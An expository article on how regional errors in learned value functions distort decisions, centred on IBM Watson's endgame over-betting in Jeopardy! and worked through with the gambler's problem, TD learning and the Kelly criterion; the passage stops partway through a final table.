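# Regional errors in learned value functions and the over-betting they cause

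## What a learned value function is and how decisions are made from it

A learned value function is a trained model, usually a neural network, that takes a description of a situation and estimates how well things will turn out from there. Game-playing programs use such models to compare moves. They are also common in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, including when developers apply it to language models. The estimates are never exact. Often this does little harm, but a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong in the same direction throughout one kind of situation, and a program that acts on its estimates will then repeat the same mistake whenever that situation comes up. An early and well-documented example is IBM's Watson, which played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its champions in 2011. Tesauro, Gondek and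 colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, reported that in certain endgames its neural network was "systematically betting too much".

### Values in a four-chip game

A gambler with fewer than four chips wants to reach four. In each round, the gambler stakes one or more chips on a toss, winning the same number with probability 0.4 and otherwise losing the stake. The gambler can't stake more chips than are needed to reach four, and play stops at four chips or at none. This is a small version of the gambler's problem, a textbook exercise that *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) solves exactly.

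The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. Here it is the number of chips, because earlier rounds do not influence later tosses. An action is the number of chips staked. The states with zero and four chips are terminal, meaning the game is over, and a near-terminal state is a few steps before a terminal one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. With one chip or three, the only legal stake is one chip, so the only real decision in the game is whether to stake one chip or both when holding two.

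The value function gives each state's expected final result under a given policy. If success counts as 1 and ruin as 0, the value is the probability of reaching four chips. For a gambler who stakes both chips when holding two, the value of two chips is 0.4, the chance of winning the toss. From one chip, the gambler must first win a toss to reach two, so the value is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. From three chips, it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The table gives the values for this policy and the more cautious one, both with this toss and with one that favours the gambler.

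| Chips held | Win chance 0.4, stake both at two | Win chance 0.4, stake one at two | Win chance 0.6, stake both at two | Win chance 0.6, stake one at two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.123 | 0.360 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.585 | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every non-terminal entry is the average of the entries that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. This is the Bellman equation, and a version of it holds in all problems of this kind. When rewards arrive along the way, the value is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a bus engine with either low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine for a period earns 1 and leaves it at high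 mileage half the time. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage, while replacing it costs 0.5 and returns the engine to low mileage. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine at high mileage, which gives a value of 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high mileage.

### Why a network replaces the table

A table for the four-chip game needs only five entries. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, according to an estimate in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), which describes a program that reached the level of the best human players. A program can play certain simplified backgammon endings perfectly from a complete table, but nobody can fill in a table for the full game. One difficulty is storage, and another is that a table entry changes only when play visits its state. In a game this large, almost every position is new.

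A neural network computes the value instead of looking it up. Its input is a list of numbers that describes the state. For Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, the list held the number of checkers at each location on the board and, in the stronger versions, some features Tesauro designed by hand. Watson's list included the three players' scores and the number of clues left. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a squashing function that keeps them between 0 and 1. The last layer outputs the value. Training adjusts the weights. Because there are far fewer weights than states, each adjustment changes the estimates for many states. This lets the network give a sensible estimate for a state that never came up in training, but it also means that similar states tend to share their errors.

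Mathematicians have proved that a network with enough internal units can approximate any nonlinear function to any desired accuracy. But Tesauro notes that finding the best possible weights for a large network is generally not feasible, and training instead finds weights that no small change would improve. The value function may also be hard to approximate, even in a game with simple rules. In the gambler's problem with infinitely divisible chips, the best attainable value is a fractal curve. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, but every interval, however small, contains points where the slope is infinite. Wang and colleagues conclude that no neural network can represent this curve exactly. They also show that if a program divides the range of capital into N equal bins with one value each, the error shrinks no faster than 1/N.

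### Two ways of training the estimator

Call the estimator v̂(s, w), where s is the state and w stands for all the weights. Monte Carlo regression trains it on final results. A game runs to its end, and every state that occurred in it becomes a training example whose target is the result G that followed. In the form that Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, give, the rule is

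w ← w + ε [G − v̂(s, w)] ∇v̂(s, w)

The bracket is the result minus the estimate. The gradient ∇v̂ is the direction in weight space that raises the estimate at s fastest, and ε is a small step size. The rule therefore moves the estimate toward the result.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait for the result. Its target is the reward r of the next step plus the discounted estimate at the next state, s′:

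w ← w + ε [r + γ v̂(s′, w) − v̂(s, w)] ∇v̂(s, w)

Bootstrapping means training a model's estimate towards its own estimate one step later. (This is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistics, which means resampling a data set.) A terminal state has no later estimate, so training uses the actual result there instead.

The four-chip game shows the difference. Suppose a table starts with 0.5 at one, two and three chips, the step size is 0.1, and a gambler with two chips stakes one chip and wins, twice in a row. Monte Carlo regression moves the entries for both two and three chips to 0.55, because the gambler reached four chips from both. TD learning moves only the entry for three chips to 0.55. The entry for two chips already equalled its target of 0.5, and it will rise only when a later game passes from two chips to three, because TD learning carries the result back from the end one step at a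 time.

TD-Gammon used a method between these two, TD(λ), in which a parameter λ sets how far back in the game each correction applies. A correction changes only the latest estimate when λ = 0, and applies at full strength to every estimate back to the opening when λ = 1. The network started from random weights and trained by playing both sides of each game.

TD learning with a table converges to the true values, usually faster than Monte Carlo regression. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, and Penedones and colleagues found cases in which TD learning ended with worse estimates than Monte Carlo regression because bootstrapping spread errors to nearby states. Neighbouring estimates can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For the gambler's problem with divisible chips, no discounting and odds against the gambler, Wang and colleagues proved that the Bellman equation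 has false solutions. One of them assigns a value of 1, meaning certain success, to every gambler with any money, and each of its values agrees exactly with the values that follow it. Monte Carlo regression would quickly expose this error, since most poor gamblers go broke.

### Where wrong values come from

The error at a state is the estimated value minus the true value, v̂(s) − v(s), so a positive error means the estimate is too high. A nonzero error can have at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

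Limited fit means the model is not flexible enough for the shape of the true values, or training did not find good weights. Suppose an estimator for the four-chip game has to return the same number for two chips as for three. If the gambler wins 40% of tosses and stakes both chips when holding two, the true values are 0.40 and 0.64, and with equal numbers of visits the best compromise is 0.52. That is 0.12 too high at two chips and 0.12 too low at three, and playing more games will not improve it. This gap is called function-approximation error.

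Even a model flexible enough to represent the true values can estimate them poorly when data is limited. If few training games pass through a group of states, the model's estimates there are mostly extrapolated from other states. Penedones and colleagues cite scarce data and limited capacity as reasons that networks fit poorly where the true value changes abruptly.

A learned value function can also be wrong because the simulator it was trained on is wrong. Developers often train on simulated play because it is easy to generate in unlimited amounts, and Rawat lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the constraints on what reinforcement learning has achieved. If a simulator of the four-chip game lets the gambler win 45% of tosses when the real figure is 40%, a model that fits the simulator perfectly will return 0.45 at two chips, which is too high, and its values at one and three chips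 will be too high as well. A bigger network or a longer training run would only make the model match the simulator's error more closely.

Single outcomes also vary by chance. The true value from two chips is 0.4, but each game ends in 1 or 0. A loss from a state with an estimated value of 0.9 therefore doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Averaging reduces this noise slowly, and the mean of 1,000 games from two chips still has a standard error of about 0.015. When the true value can't be calculated, the usual way to get a reference value is a Monte Carlo rollout, which means playing from the state to the end many times and averaging the results.

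Rollouts do not remove every source of error. For Watson, Tesauro and colleagues listed errors in the network's fit, in the simulator, and in the estimated chance of answering correctly, which was based on a limited set of test questions. When they later replaced the network with live rollouts in endgames, they eliminated the errors of fit but not the other two kinds.

### Random error and regional error

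A regional error is an approximation error that keeps the same sign across a connected or recognisable set of states. Random errors, which may be a little high in one state and a little low in the next, partly offset each other over many decisions and don't bias them in a consistent direction. Penedones and colleagues showed a clear case of regional error using a simulated agent that wandered at random through a space with two separate rooms, only one of which held a reward. The true value in the other room was zero, but a network trained by TD learning overestimated it through much of that room. Monte Carlo regression on the same data went wrong mainly in a strip along the wall. More visits to the empty room would not average out an error like the TD network's, because it has the same sign on every visit.

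What an error does to a decision depends on how the program decides. The simplest rule is the greedy choice: estimate the value of each available action and take the highest. For a stake a in the four-chip game, with s chips and win probability q, the estimate is

q · v̂(s + a) + (1 − q) · v̂(s − a)

TD-Gammon also chose its moves greedily, scoring every legal move and playing the one with the best score. Its scores were often off by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves in backgammon often requires much finer distinctions. According to Tesauro, it still played at master level because the candidate positions in any one decision differ by a single move. These positions are similar inputs to the network, so its errors on them are nearly equal and cancel when the scores are compared.

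A regional error can change the decision when the options lead to states on different sides of the region's edge. In Rawat's bus engine example, replacing the engine at high mileage is worth 4.31 and keeping it for one more period is worth 4.08. If an estimator is too high by the same amount in both states, the greedy choice is still to replace. If it is right about low mileage but more than 0.26 (about 6%) too high about high mileage, the greedy choice is to keep the engine. The engine is then still at high mileage in the next period and the error is still there, so the greedy choice is again to keep it. Each decision to keep lowers the value by only 0.23, but together they lower the value of the engine from 4.31 to 2.

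### Equity loss and over-betting

In games, the value of a state is usually called its equity. For Watson, and in most of what follows, equity is the probability of winning, but in backgammon, where some wins count double, it is the expected number of points. Equity loss is the equity of the best available action minus the equity of the action chosen. It measures the quality of a decision regardless of how the game ended, and analysts commonly estimate it by running rollouts from each alternative.

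Over-betting means staking more than the amount that maximises the true objective, here the chance of winning. Whether a bet is an over-bet depends on the odds as well as the size of the stake. In the four-chip game with a 40% chance of winning each toss, a gambler with two chips does best to stake both, for an equity of 0.4. Staking one chip, and playing as well as possible afterwards, gives 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, which is 4.8 percentage points lower. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that when the odds are against the gambler, staking the maximum is always among the best policies. Every chip staked at these odds loses a fifth of a chip on average, and the bold gambler reaches the end with the fewest chips staked. If the chance of winning a toss rises to 60%, the same two-chip bet becomes an over-bet. Its equity is 0.6, about nine percentage points below the 0.692 from staking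 one chip at a time.

Human *Jeopardy!* players tend to bet too little on Daily Doubles, clues that only one contestant may answer and must bet on before seeing. Tesauro and colleagues examined the last Daily Double of the game in more than 2,200 past episodes and found that contestants staked $2,870 on average, while the average stake recommended on the basis of rollouts was $6,220. They estimated that the contestants' bets lowered their chance of winning by between 2.9 and 4.0 percentage points per bet. A stake twice as large as a human champion would risk can therefore be correct, and it is an over-bet only if a smaller stake had higher equity.

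## Watson's Daily Double bets and the endgames it misjudged

Determining whether a smaller bet had higher equity requires estimating the chance of winning after each possible bet. IBM's researchers trained a network to make these estimates during play. They later used rollouts to check the resulting bets and found the endgame errors.

### How betting works in *Jeopardy!*

Three contestants play two rounds of 30 clues each. Clues in the second round are worth between $400 and $2,000. The contestant in control of the board picks a clue, the host reads it out, and the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the contestant's score and gives them control of the board. A wrong answer subtracts the value and lets the other two try to answer.

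One clue in the first round and two in the second are Daily Doubles, and the contestants do not know where they are. A contestant who picks one bets knowing only the clue's category and its place on the board. The minimum bet is $5. The maximum is the contestant's score or the highest clue value in the round, whichever is greater (IBM Research, *Knowing what it knows*, 2011).

The game ends with a single clue, Final Jeopardy. The contestants see its category and write down sealed bets of up to their whole score before seeing the clue, and the highest total wins. Since nobody can more than double their score, a leader with more than twice the nearest opponent's score can bet nothing and be certain to win, which is called a lockout. If the opponent has exactly half the leader's score, the leader can still guarantee at least a tie for first by betting nothing, and the opponent can tie by betting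 everything and answering correctly. Tesauro and colleagues call this a lock-tie. In an ordinary game, a tie for first counts as a win for both players, so a trailing player may be better off with exactly half the leader's score than with slightly more.

Most of Watson's wins were lockouts. Before its television appearance, it played 55 practice games against former contestants who had reached the semi-finals or final of the show's Tournament of Champions, and won 39 of them, 30 by lockout. Errors in estimating the chance of a lockout therefore affect estimates of the most common way Watson won.

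### The Game State Evaluator

The researchers called their learned value function the Game State Evaluator. Its inputs included the three players' scores, the number and total dollar value of the remaining clues, and the number of Daily Doubles still hidden. It estimated the probability that Watson would win.

According to *Some Recent Applications of Reinforcement Learning* by Barto, Thomas and Sutton, Watson's network learned by TD(λ), the same method that produced TD-Gammon, but it trained on millions of simulated games against models of human players instead of through self-play.

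For each clue, the simulator behind those games drew at random which players tried to buzz, which of them had the right answer, and who was first on the buzzer. It did not model the language of the clues. The researchers set the probabilities from the records of about 3,000 past episodes. In the model of an average contestant, a player attempts 61% of clues and is right on 87% of those attempts. In the model based on the ten best players in the records, the figures are 85.5% and 91.5%. Simulated strong players also bet nearly everything on Daily Doubles unless they were close to a certain win, because the researchers expected, correctly, that champions would bet this way against Watson.

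Watson combined the network's estimates with a separate estimate, p, of its chance of answering the Daily Double correctly. Since the clue was still hidden, p depended on how many clues in the same category Watson had already got right and wrong. If S is Watson's score and V is the network's estimate, the equity of a bet is

E(bet) = p · V(S + bet) + (1 − p) · V(S − bet)

V also takes the opponents' scores and the remaining clues as inputs, and these are the same in both terms. The calculation is the same as in the four-chip game, except that a network replaces the table. In the practice games, Watson applied it to every legal bet that was a multiple of $100 and, apart from some adjustments for risk, chose the bet with the highest result. The researchers had made the program faster by the televised match, where, according to Tesauro in *Watson's wagering strategies*, it searched every legal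 amount from $5 up. This wider search produced the odd sums that puzzled viewers.

With an earlier set of hand-written betting rules, Watson won 61% of simulated games. The network raised this to 64% with a fixed value of p, and to 67% when p varied with Watson's record in the category. Six percentage points is a large gain given that Watson bet on a Daily Double only one and a half to two times per game.

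### A bet of $6,700

For example, early in the second round of one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and each of its opponents had $4,200. Watson had answered four clues in a category correctly, and the fifth was a Daily Double. The model estimated p at 75%, the highest value it gave.

At this stage of the game, the network's estimates for a right and a wrong answer formed two smooth curves that changed gently with the size of the bet. Weighted by p, the probability of a right answer, they gave the highest equity at a bet of $9,300, which would have left Watson with either $20,300 or $1,700. The best bet depended heavily on p. It would have been the $5 minimum at 45% and the whole $11,000 at 85%.

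Watson actually bet $6,700 because the researchers had added controls on risk. It answered correctly, but a wrong answer would have left it with $4,300, still $100 ahead of both opponents. In extensive rollouts, the smaller bet had an equity of 76.4%, against 76.6% for the larger one, but it left Watson's chance of winning after a wrong answer more than ten percentage points higher.

Tesauro and colleagues describe this as a ratio of protection to lost equity of more than 50 to 1. The ratio overstates the benefit a little, because the protection applies only in the one case in four where Watson answers wrongly, while the loss in equity is an average over all cases. By the bet equation, if a wrong answer becomes ten points less damaging and equity still falls by 0.2 points, a right answer must be worth about 3.6 points less. The net loss in equity is still small.

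### Too much money near the end

The network's estimates were less reliable when few clues were left. According to Tesauro and colleagues, Watson over-bet in certain endgames because the network underestimated the potential for a lockout.

Watson's developers do not explain how a low estimate led to a high bet, but the bet equation suggests an explanation. If a right answer after a moderate bet would put Watson out of reach, its true chance of winning after that answer is already 1, and a larger bet can't improve it. But if the network's estimate is too low at that score and keeps rising with the score, the larger bet appears to gain something. In reality, it only leaves Watson worse off after a wrong answer. A similar error is possible when Watson already has a good chance of a lockout without betting much, and the network undervalues what Watson stands to lose. How far the bet moves depends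 on the slopes of the two value curves.

An endgame from the second series of practice games shows how complicated the true values can be. Watson had $19,800, its opponents had $14,300 and $13,000, and four clues remained after the Daily Double, two worth $400 and two worth $800. The researchers set Watson's chance of answering the Daily Double correctly at 71.8%, a little below their usual figure after four right answers out of four, in case their confidence estimates were too high.

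Rollouts gave an equity curve with more than one peak. The first was at about $3,000, a bet small enough to keep Watson in the lead even after a wrong answer. The curve began to climb steeply at $6,400, where a lockout became mathematically possible, and peaked again at about $12,000, where a right answer assured one. The separate curves for right and wrong answers, which the equity curve combines, also jumped every $400. Tesauro and colleagues suggest that the jumps mark scores at which Watson would need a different combination of the remaining clues to reach a lockout or another important threshold.

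The researchers published only the curve from the rollouts, not what the network would have bet, so the example doesn't show a particular mistake. It shows the kind of function the network had to approximate, with steps that a neural network tends to smooth over.

In one class of past games, a contestant far behind the leader found the last Daily Double with a few clues to go, and a $100 difference in the bet could matter. One such contestant had $5,000, against opponents with $21,400 and $2,800. In rollouts, a bet of $4,900 had an equity of 7.2%, compared with 6.4% for the full $5,000. The smaller bet was better because it kept a lock-tie possible, in which the trailing contestant has exactly half the leader's score. All second-round clues are worth multiples of $400, so ordinary clues could change the leader's score only in steps of that size, and half of it would always be an odd multiple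 of $100. After a right answer, the contestant could still reach exactly half the leader's score from $9,900 but not from $10,000.

A bet can also look too large and be correct. On the last clue before Final Jeopardy, Watson once had $26,000 against $19,800 and $4,400. It bet $16,100, though $13,600 would have been enough to secure a lockout. A right answer would secure the lockout with either bet, but a wrong answer after the larger bet would leave Watson with $9,900, half the new leader's score, and so a chance of a tie.

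### What the errors cost

To measure the errors, the researchers took many of the network's recommended bets and ran extensive rollouts on the alternatives. The average equity loss was about 0.6 percentage points per Daily Double, or less than 1.2 percentage points per game. Most of the loss came from large errors in endgames, where a single bet could lose considerably more than one percentage point.

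The 0.6-point figure covers every kind of departure from the best bet, including bets that were too small and errors made earlier in the game, so not all of it can be attributed to over-betting. Tesauro and colleagues show that the over-betting was systematic and name a cause, but they give no separate figure for it and do not report how many endgames it affected or how far the bets exceeded the best ones.

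The rollouts are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because they used the same kind of simulated opponents that the network had trained against. If real opponents bet differently in Final Jeopardy, the rollouts and the network could both be wrong about a position, and the measured equity loss would not show it. The models of Final Jeopardy betting were a likely weak point, because the researchers had divided past games into six types of situation, each with only a few hundred examples.

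The researchers tested the simulator against 55 real games between Watson and strong opponents. Before the games, they predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, and it won 70.9%. They predicted lockouts for Watson in 50.2% of games, and the actual figure was 54.5%. They were further off in predicting how often Watson would lead before Final Jeopardy, with a prediction of 80.6% and an actual figure of 89.1%. This is good agreement for a simulator that doesn't model language. But the standard error of the lockout rate was 6.7 points, so a comparison over 55 games could easily miss an error of several points, and the equity losses in question are fractions of a point. Refitting the model of champions to the results did not significantly improve the predictions overall, and it moved the predicted lockout rate slightly further from the actual one, to 49.3%.

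### Restraining the bets

The researchers dealt with the problem in several ways. They had found that taking the bet with the highest estimated equity exposed Watson to a frightening amount of risk, so the simplest fix was to keep the network as it was and change the rule that turned its estimates into bets.

First, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the bet's volatility, meaning the standard deviation of Watson's equity over the two possible outcomes. With k as the size of the penalty, the quantity to maximise becomes

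E(bet) − k · √(p(1 − p)) · [V(S + bet) − V(S − bet)]

For example, in a past episode the contestant had $10,400 and the opponents had $11,400 and $9,400. The researchers assumed a 70% chance of a right answer. Betting $1,000 gave an equity of 39% after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one, for an average of 36.6% and a volatility of 3.7 points. Betting everything gave 70% or 3%, for an average of 49.9% and a volatility of 30.7 points. The penalty would favor the $1,000 bet only if k were greater than about 0.49.

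Second, they set an absolute limit on downside risk, which they defined as how much lower equity would be after a wrong answer with the actual bet than with the minimum bet. This control is cruder. In the same episode, betting everything was much the better bet, but its downside risk was at least 28 points, so a limit of 20 points would have ruled it out.

A limit like this normally lowers the expected chance of winning, because it rules out some of the bets with the highest equity. In some of Watson's endgames it raised the chance of winning, because the network was recommending over-bets and the limit reduced them. This is good evidence that the over-betting was real, since no restriction could have improved the results if the network had already been choosing the best bets available. But the limit contained no information about lockouts and used equities from the same network, so it could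 correct a bet only when the bet happened to exceed the limit.

Much of the restraint had another purpose, which was to reduce the number of spectacular failures. Ferrucci (2011), who led the Watson project, recalled in *Smartest Machine* that at one point in the practice games Watson bet huge amounts on Daily Doubles because this gave it the best chance of winning over many games. He was unhappy with the possible damage in any one game and asked for adjustments. The team believed the large bets were correct on average, so in reducing them it chose to accept a slightly lower chance of winning.

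Together, the two controls reduced the average risk of a Daily Double bet from 16.4% to 11.3% and lowered Watson's chance of winning a game by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Repairing the endgame values

For the second series of practice games, the researchers replaced the network with rollouts for Daily Double bets in endgames. Watson could now run rollouts during a game because the researchers had made their simulation of ordinary clues and Final Jeopardy much faster, and because each simulated game had only a few clues left. The rollouts had to finish within a few seconds on a single server, since the system's other 3,000 or so processor cores were busy answering questions.

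Live rollouts removed what Tesauro and colleagues called the primary weakness in Watson's Daily Double strategy. The average equity loss per bet, over the whole game, fell from 0.6 to about 0.25 percentage points, and about half of the remaining loss came from the deliberate caution. The reduction of 0.35 points per bet is a better estimate of the loss from the network's endgame errors than the original 0.6, although it still includes errors in both directions. At one and a half to two bets per game, the reduction totals 0.5 to 0.7 points, in line with the researchers' estimate that live rollouts added 0.6 points to Watson's win rate.

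For the televised match, the researchers tried a different repair, giving the network better information. The match consisted of two games with the scores added together, so they trained a separate network for each game. They added an estimate of Watson's lockout potential to the inputs of the Game 2 network. A hand-designed formula used an S-shaped curve to convert the scores in both games and the dollar value of the remaining clues into a probability that Watson would win the match by lockout.

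The original network already received the current scores and the value of the remaining clues, which are most of the facts that determine a lockout, but it had not learned the relationship between them accurately. When that relationship was supplied as an input, the large endgame losses disappeared. This supports the original diagnosis but doesn't isolate the effect of the input, because the match format and the definition of equity changed at the same time, and the researchers reported no results for a Game 2 network without it. They wrote only that the new input "appeared" to make the evaluations highly accurate.

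In the match, equity meant the probability of finishing first plus half the probability of finishing second. By this measure, Watson's Daily Double bets lost an average of about 0.3 points each in Game 1 and 0.55 points in Game 2. The Game 2 figure is close to the original 0.6, but most of the loss in both games now came from deliberate controls on risk.

### Human contestants bet too little

Human contestants made the opposite mistake. The player with $10,400 in the example above, for whom betting everything would have been worth 13.3 percentage points more, bet $1,000. (The player answered correctly and won the game anyway.)

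The estimated loss on the last Daily Double ranges from 2.9 to 4.0 percentage points per bet because nobody knows how confident the contestants were. For the lower figure, Tesauro and colleagues replaced each contestant's bet with one chosen by rollouts, kept the contestant's actual right or wrong answer, and simulated the rest of the game. The rollouts estimated the chance of a correct answer only from contestants' average accuracy on Daily Doubles in each row of the board, which falls from about 72% in the top two rows to about 57% in the bottom row. Bets that also took the contestant's confidence into account should have done better still, so 2.9 points is a lower bound. For the higher figure, they assumed that each contestant's true chance of answering correctly was the row average. This overstates the loss because it counts a small bet as a mistake even when the contestant had good reason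 to feel unsure about the category.

The loss was much greater for contestants who were behind. Leaders bet $2,590 on average, compared with the $5,380 that rollouts recommended, and lost between 0.9 and 2.2 points. Trailing contestants bet $3,120, compared with a recommended $6,970, and lost between 4.8 and 5.5 points.

Watson's average loss of 0.25 points is far below any of these figures, though it covers Daily Doubles at every stage of the game and the human figures cover only endgames. The researchers describe Watson's betting in endgames, where it used live rollouts, as near-perfect. The network alone is harder to compare with the contestants because the researchers gave no separate average for its endgame bets. Its average loss on those bets must have been higher than its overall average of 0.6 points, since its losses were concentrated in endgames.

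Tesauro and colleagues suggest that contestants may underestimate their chance of answering correctly, be unable to calculate how a bet changes their chance of winning, or dislike the risk. Another possible reason is the clue's dollar value. The Jeopardy! Fan, a website about the show, quotes a study of 12,596 bets which found that contestants anchor heavily on that value, although it has no rational bearing on how much to bet.

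Small bets remained common in later seasons. According to J! Archive's *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Season 38*, the average bet on the first Daily Double of the second round was $3,329. The show's best players bet far more. J! Archive's *Jeopardy! Round Daily Double statistics for Jeopardy! Masters* covers 112 second-round bets in a tournament for top champions. The average was $6,904, and players bet everything 76 times. They also answered 81% of the clues correctly, which justifies larger bets than an ordinary contestant should make.

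Even a bet of $10,000 can be too small. Board Control's *How to Evaluate Daily Double Wagering*, by a former champion, applies a similar calculation to a season 42 game in which Prasad Patil, who was trailing, bet $10,000 on the last Daily Double. With eight clues left, a wrong answer would have ended Patil's realistic chances whether the bet was $10,000 or everything. A right answer gave Patil a lead of $600, and would have given a lead of $5,400 if Patil had bet everything. Assuming a 60% chance of a right answer, the $10,000 bet raised Patil's chance of winning by about 24 percentage points on average, and betting everything would have raised it by about 35.

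## How a small value error becomes an extreme bet

Whether a bet is too large or too small depends on what one more dollar would do to the bettor's chance of winning. In the bet equation from Watson's Daily Doubles, V(x) is the value of having a score of x, S is the current score and p is the chance of a right answer. With b for the bet, differentiating the equation gives

E′(b) = p · V′(S + b) − (1 − p) · V′(S − b)

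The slope V′ is how much one more dollar adds to the chance of winning. The first term is what an extra dollar on the bet gains through right answers, and the second is what it loses through wrong ones. Raising the bet helps as long as the first term is larger.

### Straight lines and all-or-nothing bets

If V is a straight line with slope c, the derivative is c(2p − 1), which does not depend on the size of the bet. The best bet is therefore the maximum if p is above one half and the minimum if p is below one half. Whelan (2026) derives the same result in *The Kelly Criterion*, where a gambler who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything on any favourable bet. After N such bets, the gambler's expected wealth is enormous, but the chance of having any money left is only p^N.

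A bet between the two limits can be best only if V bends. At such a bet the derivative is zero, so

V′(S + b) / V′(S − b) = (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.75, for example, a dollar must be worth a third as much after a right answer as after a wrong one.

The same condition holds in the four-chip game, where stakes are whole chips. When the gambler wins 60% of tosses and plays cautiously, the values from zero to four chips are 0, 0.415, 0.692, 0.877 and 1. Each chip adds two-thirds as much as the one before, which matches (1 − p)/p. A gambler with two chips who stakes one gains 0.185 with probability 0.6 and loses 0.277 with probability 0.4, so the expected change is zero. Staking the second chip as well would add only 0.123 after a win and take away another 0.415 after a loss, so staking both lowers equity by about nine points.

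A moderate bet therefore depends on the curvature of V, and a network can estimate the values closely and still get the curvature wrong. As an invented example, take a player with $10,000 whose true chance of winning, after a change of x thousand dollars, is

0.5 + 0.03x − 0.0005x²

This curve gives an equity of 15% with no money, 50% at the current score of $10,000, and 75% with $20,000. At p = 0.6 the best bet is $6,000. Now suppose a network has learned the same curve with 0.0003 in place of 0.0005. Its estimate is exact at the current score, at most two percentage points too high anywhere else, and less than one point too high on average. But the bet with the highest estimated equity is now $10,000, the player's whole score. The curvature is in the denominator of the formula for the best bet, so making it 40% too small makes the bet 67% too large.

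The mistake changes the bet a lot but lowers the true equity only from 51.8% at $6,000 to 51.0% at $10,000, because the equity curve is nearly flat around its peak. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe this as an error-squared principle: when the payoff is a smooth function of the action, halving the error in a probability cuts the resulting loss to about a quarter. They exclude probabilities close to 0 or 1 and situations in which crossing a critical value changes the outcome abruptly, and endgames near a lockout have both features.

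### One wrong value out of three

The next example, also invented, has only two options. A player who makes no bet has a 0.90 chance of winning the game. Betting would raise this to 0.97 after a right answer and lower it to 0.60 after a wrong one. The chance of a right answer is 0.72, so betting gives a 0.72 × 0.97 + 0.28 × 0.60 = 0.8664 chance of winning, and the player should not bet.

| | No bet | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Value of betting | Choice |
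|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.8664 | No bet |
| Only the no-bet value too low | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.8664 | Bet |
| All three values too low by 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.8064 | No bet |

If a network estimates the no-bet value at 0.84, the greedy choice is to bet, which loses 3.4 percentage points of equity. If all three estimates are 0.06 too low, the total error is larger, but the choice is still right because equal errors don't change which option ranks highest.

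With the true values in the example, the player should bet only if the chance of a right answer is above 81%. Misestimating the no-bet value alone, at 0.84, lowers that threshold to 65%. This error has its full effect because the player is certain to get the no-bet value by declining, whereas the values after a right or wrong answer are weighted by their probabilities. The estimate after a wrong answer would have to be 12 points too high to cause the same mistake.

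An error of the same size can also cause under-betting. Suppose the true values are the same but the player is 90% sure of the answer. Betting is now worth 0.933, so the player should bet. If the network estimates the value after a right answer as 0.91 instead of 0.97, the estimated value of betting falls to 0.879 and the greedy choice is to decline, which loses 3.3 points. Underestimating a strong position therefore makes the player bet too much if they already hold it, but too little if they can reach it only by winning the bet. So we could not have predicted Watson's over-betting in its endgames from the direction of the value error alone.

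*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) studies how errors in estimated values affect greedy choices in general. When there are a few separate options and the best is well ahead of the second-best, moderate errors don't change the choice. A continuous range of bets has no such gap, because a bet one dollar from the best is almost as good. The effect of an error then depends on how quickly equity falls as the bet moves away from the best one, and on how smoothly the error varies from one bet to the next.

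Let equity fall by c·d² at a distance d from the best bet, and let the errors at the best bet and at another bet differ by at most L·d. A greedy choice can land on the other bet only if the difference in error makes up for the fall in equity, so c·d² is at most L·d. The bet is then off by at most L/c, and the loss is at most L²/c. In favourable cases, the loss from greedy choices with n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/n, even though the error in the estimates shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A network that fits a smooth curve through a step in the true values loses much of this protection, because its error changes sharply between bets just below the step and bets just above it.

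Aldous and Bruss extend their principle to choices between two options, such as booking an indoor or an outdoor wedding venue when the chance of rain is uncertain. A small error rarely changes the choice, and when it does, the two options are nearly equal, so the average loss is again proportional to the square of the error. This assumes that decisions are spread smoothly around the break-even point. If a program repeatedly reaches states like the one in the table and makes the same error, it loses 3.4 points each time.

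### Repeated bets and the Kelly criterion

In *Jeopardy!* the value of a score comes from the rules of the game. A gambler who repeatedly bets part of a bankroll needs another measure of what money is worth, and a common choice is the logarithm of wealth. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet.

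The reason for the logarithm is that repeated bets multiply. At even money, a gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If the gambler wins a proportion p of a long series of bets, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

G(f) = p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

When V is log wealth, its slope is one divided by wealth. At even odds, the condition for the best bet then becomes (1 − f)/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/p, which gives f = 2p − 1. For other odds, the best fraction of wealth to bet is the expected profit per dollar divided by the profit per dollar on a winning bet.

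The table shows what happens when the true chance of winning is 55% and the gambler bets the Kelly stake for some other figure.

| Believed chance of winning | Stake | Growth per bet | Final wealth after 550 wins in 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | 43 times the start |
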